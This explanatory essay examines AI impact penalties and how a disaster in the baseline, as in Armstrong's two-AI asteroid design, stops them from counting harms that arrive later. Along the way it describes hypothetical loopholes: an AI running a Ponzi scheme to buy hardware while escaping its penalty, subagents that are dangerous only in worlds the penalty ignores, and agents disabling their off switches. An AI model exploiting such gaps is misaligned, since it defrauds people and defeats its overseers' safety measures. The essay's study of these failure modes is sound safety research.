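# Impact penalties for AI when the comparison world ends in disaster

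## What an impact penalty is and what it compares

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system has changed the world. The designer measures this change by comparing the actual world with a baseline, which is a state or course of events that represents how things would otherwise have gone. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room scores worse than one that walks around it, because the vase is whole in the baseline.

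The scheme fails to penalize some delayed harms. Suppose the baseline contains a disaster, after which nothing depends on what the system did before it. If a harm takes effect only after the disaster, the actual world and the baseline are equally ruined by then, so the comparison shows no difference. The system loses no reward, even though the damage would have been grave without the disaster. Someone raised this worry in 2015 in a comment under *high impact from low impact*, a forum post about an asteroid on course for the Earth.

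In the same year, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) set out the general idea of penalising impact. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind, Oregon State University and UC Berkeley turned it into formulas that a learning agent could compute, and tested them on small grid worlds. People still build on the idea in 2026. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts one of those penalties to language-model agents, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws the line between benefit and detriment at the value the world attains with no agent deployed. Work on side effects now largely concerns language-model agents that send email and edit records, and much of it simply counts unwanted changes. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorised changes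 in 15.2% of 2,211 runs by eleven models.

### Why penalise impact at all

A reward function is the rule that scores an agent's behaviour, and in reinforcement learning the agent learns whatever behaviour scores best. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out that this rule must cover both what the agent should do and what it should avoid doing along the way. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should not knock over the vases, and a program removing a computer virus should leave the user's other files alone. They connect this with the frame problem, described by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969, which is the problem of stating everything an action does not change, when the list is endless. Designers usually patch the reward function after each mishap, but this helps only with side effects that someone has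 already seen or foreseen.

The list gets longer for a powerful system. In Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a person's cancer by killing her along with all her cells. If a designer adds a clause against killing people, the system may imprison them instead, so the designer has to add a clause against that, and then others about happiness and free will. Armstrong and Levinstein propose asking the AI to change little instead of writing the list. A paperclip-making AI would then make a few more paperclips and do nothing else of note.

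An impact penalty uses "little change" as a stand-in for "no harm". To explain why this is reasonable, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward a designer would ideally write into a part about the task and a part about everything else in the environment. The task part is relatively easy to specify, since the designer built the agent for that task. For the other part, they borrow an observation from Rohin Shah and colleagues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an agent that disturbs little will mostly disturb little of value. Lindner and colleagues call the result a coarse approximation. The argument assumes that the world is in reasonable order by default, so it doesn't apply to a world that is about to end.

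In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give a different reason. They treat reward design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, watch what the agent does with it, and then supply a better one. This works only if the mistakes made in the meantime can still be corrected. A better reward function won't restore an expensive machine that a factory robot has already wrecked. So the agent should preserve its ability to do well at other objectives, in the hope that the right one is among them.

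Designers could also ban such damage outright, which works well enough in a known setting with known dangers but is too strict as a general rule. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase with an omelette. Breaking eggs is just as irreversible as breaking a vase, but an omelette requires it, so a rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state would forbid omelettes however large the reward. A penalty instead reduces the agent's reward for doing damage. The reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the benefit of saving a second or two by walking through the vase is too small to outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

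### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall utility as

$$U = u - \mu R.$$

Here $u$ scores the active goal, $R$ measures impact, and the number $\mu$ sets how much impact matters relative to the goal. $u$ has an upper bound and $R$ has none, so that the AI cannot make up for a huge impact with a still larger gain on its goal.

Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal passes through a wire in some noisy medium, say an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of getting lost. Call the event that the signal arrives $X$, and the event that it does not $\neg X$. Impact is then the difference between the future to expect given $X$ and the future to expect given $\neg X$. Down at the level of atoms everything always differs, so they describe each world $w$ coarsely,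 by a list $V_w$ of millions or billions of varied quantities: the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their candidates for $R$ is the largest gap in probability over all such descriptions,

$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|.$$

This penalty compares two forecasts of the world, each taken as a whole. Reinforcement learning gives reward at each time step, so later authors needed a penalty for each step.

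For that they use a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over time. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, which is a full description of everything relevant. The agent picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A rule for picking actions is a policy. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value. One of the actions is the no-op, doing nothing for one time step, and Krakovna and colleagues assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. (Whether doing nothing is *safe* is another matter, as anyone at the wheel of a moving car knows.)

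In these terms the agent's total reward at step $t$ is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state for the moment just after the action, $d$ is the deviation measure that turns the difference between the two states into a number, and $\beta$ is the weight. Other authors write $\lambda$ or $\mu$ for the weight. A designer can choose the baseline, the measure and the weight separately, which is convenient for analysis, because a fault in the penalty can often be traced to one of them.

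The penalty's weight, $\beta$, has the least theory behind it. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever gave the best behaviour. They judged behaviour by a hidden score of what the designer really wanted, and nobody has such a score outside a toy world.

### Three baselines and one vase

In a simple example, a robot crosses a room in ten steps. A vase stands on the shortest route, and the robot knocks it over and breaks it on step three. On step five, a woman at the table finishes her sandwich, which has nothing to do with the robot. The broken vase counts as a deviation of 1 whenever the vase is intact in the baseline, and the missing sandwich counts as a deviation of 1 whenever the sandwich is still there in the baseline. The example ignores discounting and the robot's own position.

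The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when somebody switched the agent on, $s'_t = s_0$. The vase was whole then, so the robot incurs a penalty for it at every step from the third to the tenth, eight times in all. The sandwich was there too, so the robot also incurs a penalty for it six times, which brings the total to $14\beta$. Turner and colleagues note that even the moving hands of a clock count against an agent under this baseline. The baseline also gives the robot an incentive to take the sandwich away from the woman, a kind of meddling called interference.

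The inaction baseline compares the actual world with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. This baseline state is usually written $s_t^{(0)}$, the state at time $t$ after only no-ops since time 0. The woman eats her sandwich in that world too, so the sandwich adds nothing to the penalty. The vase still stands there, so the robot's penalty is $8\beta$. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is similar but assumes the agent was never turned on, which also removes any effect an idle agent has by being in the room. Because the penalty for the vase recurs at every step, the agent gains by undoing its effects later. This is called offsetting, and it is not always desirable.

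Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. On step three, the robot breaks the vase, whereas in the baseline it stops just short of it, so the penalty is $\beta$. On step four, the robot stops among the shards in the baseline. The vase is then broken in both cases, so it adds no further penalty. Each action is penalized once, on the same step that it is rewarded, and the total penalty for the crossing is $\beta$.

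These baselines are meant to filter out whatever the agent did not cause, not to show how things ought to go. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe the baseline as what happens by default, and they accept that the default can be bad. In a forum discussion of her post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020) applies this even to deaths. She says that if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This rule is sensible for everyday tasks, but it also filters out a catastrophe that was coming anyway, along with every later difference that the catastrophe would have erased.

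### Putting a number on the difference

An obvious way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

(This $R$ is not Armstrong and Levinstein's $R$.) With the discount $\gamma_r$ set to 1, reachability is the best chance of ever getting to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state that the agent can reach with certainty in ten steps scores about 0.90. The unreachability measure, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, is crude. Once a single irreversible thing has happened, the agent can't get back to $s'_t$ and the measure stays at its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

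Krakovna and colleagues' answer is relative reachability, which looks at all states and averages how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big).$$

$|S|$ is the number of states. A room with ten squares for the robot to stand on and one vase, whole or broken, has twenty states. With the vase whole, the robot can reach all twenty; with it broken, only ten. Without discounting, the deviation is 10/20, or 0.5. With two vases there are forty states, and breaking one vase costs 0.5 while breaking both costs 0.75. The second vase therefore adds only 0.25, and by the same arithmetic a tenth would add about a thousandth. The additions shrink because the measure treats all states as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with human feedback.

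One of their grid worlds tested this point. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. With every baseline, the agent took the short path under the unreachability measure and behaved almost perfectly under relative reachability.

Attainable utility did equally well on the box. It starts from the thought that being able to reach states matters less than being able to achieve things. Take $m$ other reward functions, called auxiliary, number them from 1 to $m$, and let $V_i(s)$ be the best discounted score an agent could get on number $i$ starting from state $s$. The measure is the average change in these scores:

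$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|V_i(s_t) - V_i(s'_t)\big|.$$

Turner and colleagues, who devised it, compare the agent's action directly with the no-op and divide the sum by the total score attainable after a no-op, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. In their experiments, the choice of auxiliary rewards mattered surprisingly little. Five rewards drawn at random were enough to keep the agent from most side effects in small grid worlds, apparently because breaking things interferes with many goals at once.

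When the agent reaches its goal in their set-up, the episode stops, every auxiliary score falls to zero, and the penalty equals the full weight $\lambda$. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so finishing is worth $1 - \lambda$, and the agent never finishes if $\lambda$ is above 1.

Both measures count the agent's *own* options. In a comment on Vika's post, TurnTrout points out that an agent that breaks vases on the far side of the planet may therefore receive no penalty, because those vases are not involved in anything it could achieve.

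The two formulas also differ in what they do with gains. Relative reachability, as written above, uses a truncated difference: it counts losses relative to the baseline and sets gains to zero. Attainable utility uses an absolute difference, in which a gain costs as much as a loss. Nothing ties either choice to either measure. Both measures fit the pattern

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big),$$

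where $x$ runs over states or over auxiliary goals, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f(d)$ is $\max(d, 0)$ for the truncated version and $|d|$ for the absolute one.

Turner and colleagues defend penalizing an agent for gaining abilities with the case of an agent that will be shut down if it does nothing. The agent can achieve nearly every goal better if it stays on, so a truncated penalty, which counts only losses, doesn't discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues found this behavior with the inaction baseline. Agents under the truncated versions of both measures disabled their off switch, while agents under the absolute versions left it alone. They also note that an absolute penalty gets in the way of desirable change.

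### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline needs one more part to catch delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is still whole, as it is in the baseline, where the agent is holding it. A few steps later, the vase hits the pavement. By then the penalty compares a later action with doing nothing, and doing nothing at that step would not have saved the vase. The vase breaks in both cases, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

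Inaction rollouts, which forecast what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state on, fix this problem. When the agent lets go of the vase, it runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state. The vase falls and breaks in the rollout from the actual state, but stays in the agent's hand in the one from the baseline state. The penalty is based on comparing the two forecasts, so it penalizes the drop when it happens.

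A measure built on the agent's best options catches part of this on its own, because once a vase is in mid-air, the agent can't return it to the shelf. The measure fails where the agent *could* still step in but will not. If the agent sets a vase on a conveyor belt that ends in a drop, it can still save the vase until the last moment, so the measure registers almost nothing. Turner and colleagues work out a case with an off switch. The agent can disable the switch now or one step later, and because the later chance is still open, disabling it now incurs a penalty of 1. Comparison with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their setting of $\gamma = 0.996$.

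How far ahead should the forecasts run? In their planning experiments Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single point, nine steps in, so an effect that first appears on step ten costs nothing. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole rollout with declining weights. In place of $V_x(s)$ they use the rollout value

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big),$$

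where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing from $s_t$. If a harm shows up after $n$ steps and then lasts for ever at a constant size, the weights from step $n$ onward add up to $\gamma^n$, and that is the fraction of the full penalty which the agent pays. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a vase that takes five steps to fall costs 95% of what an immediate breakage would. A harm that takes five hundred steps to appear costs less than 1%.

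The "for ever" in that calculation is an assumption about the future. Both rollouts are forecasts of the same world, so if something is coming that will flatten the building, it arrives in both.

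## The asteroid example and the objection to it

People raised the worry about disasters in the baseline while discussing a different problem, that a low-impact AI can only do small things. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to get something large and good out of such an AI without loosening the penalty in general. In his test case, an object is on course for the Earth, and a laser can destroy it if someone supplies the right coordinates.

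A single low-impact AI won't supply the coordinates. In the baseline, where the AI never started, the asteroid hits. If the AI gives the coordinates, the asteroid doesn't hit, and almost everything about the Earth is different afterwards, which is about as large an impact as there is. The designers could reduce the weight $\mu$ until the AI helped, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn against this because nobody knows the right value, and the reduction that gets the AI to act may take it straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

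Armstrong's first answer was to exempt one output wire from the penalty. In *Reduced impact AI*, an earlier post in which the threat is a comet and the laser is on the moon, he lets the AI affect the future only through that wire. The penalty compares the world in which the AI sent the coordinates with one in which the AI never started and random fluctuations in a gas happened to type the same coordinates. The laser destroys the comet in both worlds, so the AI isn't penalized for saving the Earth, but it is still penalized for effects it has by other routes. However, the exemption covers whatever the AI sends down the wire, which could be much worse than coordinates. In April 2015 Armstrong wrote that the exemption felt like cheating, and he proposed a design without it.

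### Two AIs and one laser

The laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate, and in the new design a separate AI works out each one. Each AI has the goal of outputting its own coordinate correctly and a penalty for impact. The designers tell each to assume that noise scrambles the other's signal. For the first AI, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The y-coordinate that reaches the laser will be wrong.
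2. The laser will therefore miss, whatever x-coordinate it receives.
3. The asteroid will hit the Earth in any case, so a correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing.
4. A correct x-coordinate serves the AI's goal and incurs almost no penalty, so the AI outputs it.

The second AI goes through the same steps with the coordinates swapped. In fact nothing scrambles either signal, so both correct numbers arrive and the laser destroys the asteroid.

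Armstrong and Levinstein tell the same story about two AIs called Alice and Bob, and they make the assumption more exact. An event $X$ switches Alice on and an event $Y$ switches Bob on, and both events are very likely. Alice is indifferent, or nearly so, to how the world turns out if Bob is on. If Bob is off, Alice's goal is to output the right x-coordinate while having a low impact. With the measure of impact given earlier, Alice's penalty becomes

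$$R_{\text{Alice}} = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X, \neg Y) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, \neg Y)|.$$

Both terms describe worlds without Bob, so the asteroid hits in both. This is conditional low impact, which means low impact measured only in the worlds where a stated assumption holds, whether or not the assumption is actually true.

Alice doesn't have to believe anything false. In *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong calls it dangerous to give an AI false beliefs, partly because they may not be stable, and he changes the AI's utility instead. Suppose that Alice's utility is some constant $C$ in every world where Bob is on, and let $U(a)$ be the value of action $a$ with Bob off, penalty included. The total value of the action is then

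$$P(Y)\cdot C + P(\neg Y)\cdot U(a).$$

As long as Alice can't affect whether Bob is on, the first term is the same for every action, so her choice depends only on the second. She therefore chooses exactly as if Bob were off, even if she is 99.9999% sure that Bob is on.

The trick works only while the two AIs can't observe each other. If Alice and Bob are robots that can move around, each will see that the other is on but will have to act as though the other were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots to come up with complicated explanations for what they see, and say the robots' behaviour is then likely to become undefined.

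The paper claims that, for AIs that stay put, the design still rules out bad impacts, such as something dangerous hidden in the coordinates or an escape followed by a takeover. But the penalty doesn't measure effects in the world where both AIs are on, so the claim also requires that anything that would do damage in that world would make a noticeable difference in the world where Bob is off.

### The Ponzi scheme

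A commenter on the April post found a case where that step fails. The commenter wrote that the designers had better be sure the AI has no options with terrible long-term effects that the asteroid would prevent. For example, the AI might start a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' deposits, and spend the money on computing hardware. To keep its impact low, it would choose customers who don't plan to withdraw their deposits until after the asteroid strikes, and who would otherwise have saved the same amount elsewhere.

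Both conditions matter. People who would have saved the money anyway don't change their spending, so the economy stays close to the baseline. The fraud also goes undiscovered before the strike if nobody asks for their money by then. After the strike, no customers or hardware remain, just as none would without the scheme. The AI also has a reason to run the scheme, since more hardware could make it more certain of its coordinate.

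There are four combinations of Alice and Bob being on or off:

| | Bob off | Bob on |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice off** | The asteroid hits. There was no scheme. | The asteroid hits. There was no scheme. |
| **Alice on and running the scheme** | The asteroid hits before the scheme collapses. | The laser stops the asteroid. The scheme collapses and the savers lose their money. |

Alice's penalty compares the two cells under "Bob off", which hardly differ. But the designers have done their best to bring about the outcome in the bottom-right cell, where the asteroid never arrives and the customers ask for their savings after the money is gone.

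The crux of the objection is that the scheme is harmless only if the asteroid strikes, and the design is meant to prevent that. A more reliable laser makes the uncounted harm more certain. Better forecasting wouldn't help, because Alice could predict the collapse in every detail and still give it no weight, since it happens only in worlds to which Alice is indifferent.

The loophole covers only harm that comes after the asteroid would have hit and falls on things it would have destroyed. Large purchases of hardware before then would move prices and orders, and a penalty built on billions of variables might pick that up. Self-replicating probes on their way to other planets would survive the loss of the Earth, so the penalty might also pick up their effects, since one of Armstrong and Levinstein's sample variables is the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. But a dam built to fail in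 thirty years would escape the penalty. An AI that can only send one number to a laser has little chance to build dams or sell investments, so the objection applies mainly to agents that can act more freely, which Armstrong hoped to move on to.

A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* had earlier come close to the same point, noting that if the designers restrict the output too tightly, the AI may do something useless and pass the impact test trivially, because the comet destroys the AI and everything else. Later in that discussion, someone suggested an AI that lets the comet break up into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth. Armstrong's test there looked for traces of the AI after fifty years, and the dust would hide the Earth from the rest of the universe for most of that time.

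### Would an AI act on the assumption?

Other commenters on the April post doubted that the construction would work at all. One pointed out that the AI must allow some chance that people will get the right y-coordinate some other way, in which case a correct x-coordinate saves the planet. The correction is fair, because Armstrong had written that the laser would certainly miss. If that chance is one in a thousand, a correct x-coordinate raises the probability that the planet survives by about a thousandth. The penalty is then small but not zero, and the design works only if the AI gains more from being right than it loses to the penalty.

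The same commenter asked why anyone should tell the first AI about the second, when it would be simpler to ask only for an x-coordinate. But an AI asked only for an x-coordinate can guess that somebody has the y-coordinate. It would then expect the laser to hit, and would refuse.

Another commenter sarcastically congratulated Armstrong on outsmarting an AI, objecting that it would surely realise people might try such tricks and would send a wrong number if it thought a trick likely enough. Someone else feared that an AI that can't trust what people tell it might kill everyone and then do nothing, so that nobody could trick it into a large impact again. Armstrong referred readers who worried about lying to *Utility vs Probability* and a related post. That answers the first objection, since an AI with the altered utility can know all about the other one and there is no lie for it to detect.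 It answers the fear about killing less well, because everyone is about to die anyway in the world that Alice's penalty examines, so killing them early makes a difference only until the strike.

A commenter who had read both posts then asked what the second coordinate was for. The commenter argued that if designers can make an AI act on an assumption despite the evidence, they don't need the coordinate, and if they can't, the coordinate won't fool the AI either. Armstrong replied that he was trying to avoid defining hard concepts such as "deflect the meteor but without having undue impact on the world". Reduced impact seemed easier to define, and a false belief much easier, so he hoped to achieve the same goal by combining them.

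This explains why he wanted an assumption, but not why he wanted two AIs. A single AI that cared only about worlds in which the laser's trigger fails would give both coordinates by the same reasoning. It would also be just as free to run a Ponzi scheme. The commenter seems to have been right that the second AI is unnecessary.

Another reader showed that splitting the task is more interesting where there is no disaster. Suppose people want the answer to a yes-or-no question $Q$. They pick an unimportant yes-or-no question $H$ that AIs can answer and people can't, with yes and no equally likely. The first AI reports whether $Q$ and $H$ have different answers, the second reports the answer to $H$, and each assumes the other will output a coin flip. If the reports are "different" and "no", the answer to $Q$ must be yes. With a coin flip in place of either report, the combined answer would be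 right only half the time, so each AI calculates that people will learn nothing about $Q$ from its honest report.

Armstrong called this an interesting generalisation. It also shows that the loophole described in the Ponzi objection comes from the asteroid, not from splitting the task. Nothing in this version wipes out the future, so if one of the AIs planted some slow-acting harm, the harm would normally occur in the assumed world as well as in the real one, and the penalty would count it.

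Vanessa Kosoy raised a further doubt under Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), which announced his paper with Levinstein. She wrote that if people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can build a safe system that just solves the mathematical problem. If they want the AI to figure out the physics for itself, she argued, even a "correct x coordinate" can be dangerous, because it may influence the world through an unintended mechanism. A reply on the LessWrong copy of the post was that the asteroid is only an example of how two uncoordinated AIs can minimise impact, not a plan for deflecting asteroids. That answers Kosoy's first point but not her second, because Alice's penalty would miss any unintended effects that appeared only after the strike.

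### The subagent problem

Armstrong himself mentioned another weakness, the subagent problem, in the April post, and he called it a critical flaw in a follow-up eleven days later. Alice could get the x-coordinate to the laser by building a robot that outputs the coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The robot is harmless when Bob is off, so Alice incurs no penalty for building it, but nothing restrains it when Bob is on.

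His proposed repair starts from the robot's behaviour with Bob off. Alice can't foresee every situation the robot will meet, so the robot probably has to be safe in a general way to count as low impact in that case. If it behaves the same way with Bob on, it should be safe in reality too. Armstrong therefore wanted to give Alice an extra requirement. A superintelligent reader who sees her output and knows that she is relying on some assumption should be unable to work out that the assumption concerns Bob.

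Armstrong and Levinstein try a similar approach, in which Alice would form general concepts of low impact, such as not taking over the world, and write them into the robot's code. But a concept like "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts" also counts as low impact under Alice's assumption. It looks artificial, but they know of no easy way to tell artificial concepts from natural ones. They compare this problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date fits "grue" as well as it fits "green".

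Neither repair would stop the Ponzi scheme. A robot can sell fraudulent investments in the same way whether Bob is on or off, and only the consequences differ, because the asteroid arrives in one world and not in the other. The robot's code need not mention Bob, even indirectly, so the superintelligent reader would find nothing. In the subagent problem, by contrast, the robot's behaviour depends on whether the assumption is true.

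### An asteroid that might miss

In July 2015 Armstrong tried a more ambitious version in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. Each AI has to write the goals of a robot that wanders around, may well meet the other AI's robot, and then aims the laser. Those goals can refer only to yes-or-no facts about the world, and switching the other AI on must not make any combination of those facts more than 100 times as likely or less than a hundredth as likely. A meeting between the robots fails this test because it is almost certain if the other AI is on and almost impossible if it is off. The robot's goals therefore can't refer to the meeting, and the robot has no reason to change its behaviour when they meet.

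The fate of the Earth, however, has to pass the test, because Armstrong wants the robot's definition of low impact to still apply in the world where the laser works. So in this version the asteroid isn't certain to hit, and a well-aimed laser only cuts the chance of a strike by a factor of about ten. Suppose the chance of a strike is 90% if the laser misses and 9% if it is aimed correctly. A strike becomes ten times less likely, and the chance of escape rises about ninefold, from 10% to 91%. Both changes are within the limit. If the chance of a strike were 99.9% to begin with, the same laser would raise the chance of escape from 0.1% to about 90%, a factor of 900, and the design would fail the test.

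The uncertainty also makes the Ponzi scheme less attractive. If the asteroid misses one time in ten even without the laser, the scheme collapses in a tenth of the futures that the penalty covers. The AI now incurs some penalty for that late harm, though it is heavily discounted.

Armstrong wrote that he wasn't sure the idea was sound, and the comments gave him reason to doubt it. One reader asked whether the AI could build a robot whose only goal was to create another machine with certain code. Armstrong himself described the worst case, in which the code starts a nuclear war only if the other AI is on. The limit on changes in probability offers some protection, but not enough, because even a hundredfold rise in the chance of nuclear war would be terrible.

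One suggestion in the thread was to lower the limit from 100 to 2 and make an exception for the asteroid. Someone would announce a week later whether the asteroid had missed, and the penalty would compare only worlds in which it had. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention that designers could condition on a successful deflection. The suggestion was meant to address robots and nuclear wars, but a penalty calculated this way would also apply to the Ponzi scheme, because its customers survive in those worlds and want their money back.

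### Assumed disasters and predicted disasters

A disaster can enter a baseline by prediction or by stipulation, and the asteroid example combines the two. The asteroid strike is predicted, since the asteroid is on its way and will hit if nothing stops it. The designers stipulate the laser's failure by having Alice evaluate worlds in which Bob is off, although they have made sure to switch Bob on.

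When designers stipulate a disaster in the baseline, they know that the baseline doesn't match the world they expect. If their plan works, the harms that the disaster would have erased will happen. Even an agent that is right about everything can ignore this real outcome. But the designers chose the assumption, so they can replace it with one that doesn't end in disaster.

A disaster can also enter the baseline without a false assumption, if the agent's best forecast of what would happen without it includes one. Armstrong and Levinstein's ordinary baseline, in which the AI never started, works this way. Suppose a single AI, with no Bob and no laser, correctly predicts a fatal asteroid. It too can run the Ponzi scheme without any penalty for the collapse, but here the customers really do die before they miss their money, so the penalty ignores a loss that never occurs.

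The loss becomes real if the forecast is wrong or if somebody averts the disaster, perhaps with a laser that the agent didn't know about. The danger therefore depends on how reliable the agent's forecast is. Designers can't remove this danger by dropping an assumption, because the agent predicts the disaster from its own model of the world.

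## How a coming disaster shrinks the penalty on harm

How much a disaster reduces the penalty depends on when the harm takes effect, how long it would have lasted without the disaster, and how likely the disaster is. This is true whether the designers assume the disaster or the agent predicts it. The illustrative calculation below adds a disaster and round numbers to the published definitions, and doesn't report an experiment.

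### A state that nothing leaves

Let $z$ be the ruined state of the world. Every course of events enters $z$ at time $T$, whatever the agent does, and none ever leaves it. From then on the actual state and the baseline state are both $z$, so

$$d(s_k; s'_k) = d(z; z) = 0 \quad \text{for all } k \ge T.$$

All the measures that compare states give a penalty of zero when both states are $z$. Getting from $z$ to $z$ takes no steps, so the unreachability is $1 - 1 = 0$. Relative reachability and attainable utility subtract the value of $z$ from itself, so the result is zero whether they use truncated or absolute differences.

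*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes how to turn a decision process with discounting into one without it. The method adds a terminal state that gives no reward and has no exit, and gives every other state some chance of leading there. A distant reward then counts for less because the agent may reach the terminal state before collecting it. A disaster reduces distant penalties in the same way.

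With the starting-state baseline, as with the others, breaking a vase adds to the agent's total penalty only until $T$. After that, the ruined world differs enormously from the world when somebody switched the agent on, but it differs just as much whether or not the agent broke the vase.

### Lasting harm and late harm

Suppose the agent breaks something at time $t$, and without the disaster it would stay broken for ever, with a constant deviation of $D$. The weights in an inaction rollout add up to 1, so the full penalty is $\beta D$. If the disaster comes at $T$, only the weights for the first $T - t$ steps still count, and the deviation shrinks to

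$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}\gamma^k D = \big(1-\gamma^{T-t}\big)D.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps left, the agent incurs about 10% of the full penalty. With a hundred steps left it incurs 63%, and with three hundred, 95%. The inaction baseline without rollouts gives the same fractions, because the agent then incurs $\beta D$ at every step until $T$ and discounts the later penalties by the same $\gamma$. If the agent instead compares the two futures at a single point, as Turner and colleagues' planning agents did, it incurs the full penalty if the disaster comes after that point and none if it comes before.

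If harm takes $n$ steps to appear, the penalty loses its early weights as well. The fraction left is $\gamma^n - \gamma^{T-t}$ if the harm appears before the disaster, and zero if it doesn't. With ten steps left, the penalty for a vase that falls for five steps before it breaks is 4.7% of the full penalty. For a dam that gives way after fifteen steps, the penalty is zero, compared with 86% in a world without the disaster. The penalty for the Ponzi scheme is also zero, because its harm would appear only after the disaster.

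Raising $\beta$ would only partly make up for this. With ten steps left, the designers would have to multiply it by about ten to restore the penalty on the broken vase. But some effects repair themselves, such as a doorway that the agent blocks for three steps. If this also counts as a deviation of $D$, it receives 3% of the full penalty with or without the disaster. The penalty on the vase is normally 34 times as large as the penalty on the doorway, but only about three times as large when the disaster is ten steps away. Multiplying $\beta$ by ten would correct the penalty on the vase, but it would also make the penalty on the doorway ten times too large and leave the penalty on the dam at zero.

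The agent's rewards also stop at $T$, which limits the problem. If breaking the vase brings in a steady income, the income shrinks by the same fraction as the penalty, so the agent makes the same choice as it would without the disaster. The disaster favours harm only when the gain comes sooner than the damage.

A fixed planning horizon has the same effect as a certain disaster. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats AI agents' actions as risks to underwrite and fixes a finite horizon $T$. It defines a side effect as a change to the next state of things like ledgers, databases or legal commitments, compared with a no-op, that the agent can't freely and instantly undo. A payment or an email can meet that definition at once. But the model leaves out any loss that arises after $T$, even if the world carries on as usual.

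### Disasters that may not come

Now let the disaster have probability $p$, and let $D$ stand for the deviation that a late harm would add if the disaster stayed away. If the harm shows up only after $T$, its expected penalty is $\beta(1-p)D$, so an act with gain $g$ pays when

$$g > \beta(1-p)D.$$

Suppose $D = 100$ and $\beta = 1$. Without a disaster, the agent does the harm only for a gain of more than 100. At $p = 0.9$, as in the earlier example where Armstrong's asteroid might miss, the gain has to exceed 10. At $p = 0.99$, it only has to exceed 1.

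This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and if 0.99 is the true probability of disaster, the penalty is the right size, because the harm has only a 1% chance of happening. But when disaster is nearly certain, the penalty is very sensitive to small errors in the agent's estimate. If the agent estimates 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99, the penalty is a tenth of what it should be. The slightly larger error of estimating 0.51 when the true probability is 0.5 reduces the penalty by only 2%.

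Some dangers have no date. If the disaster has the same chance $h$ of striking at every step, the world survives $k$ steps with probability $(1-h)^k$, and a lasting harm keeps the fraction

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k(1-h)^k = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

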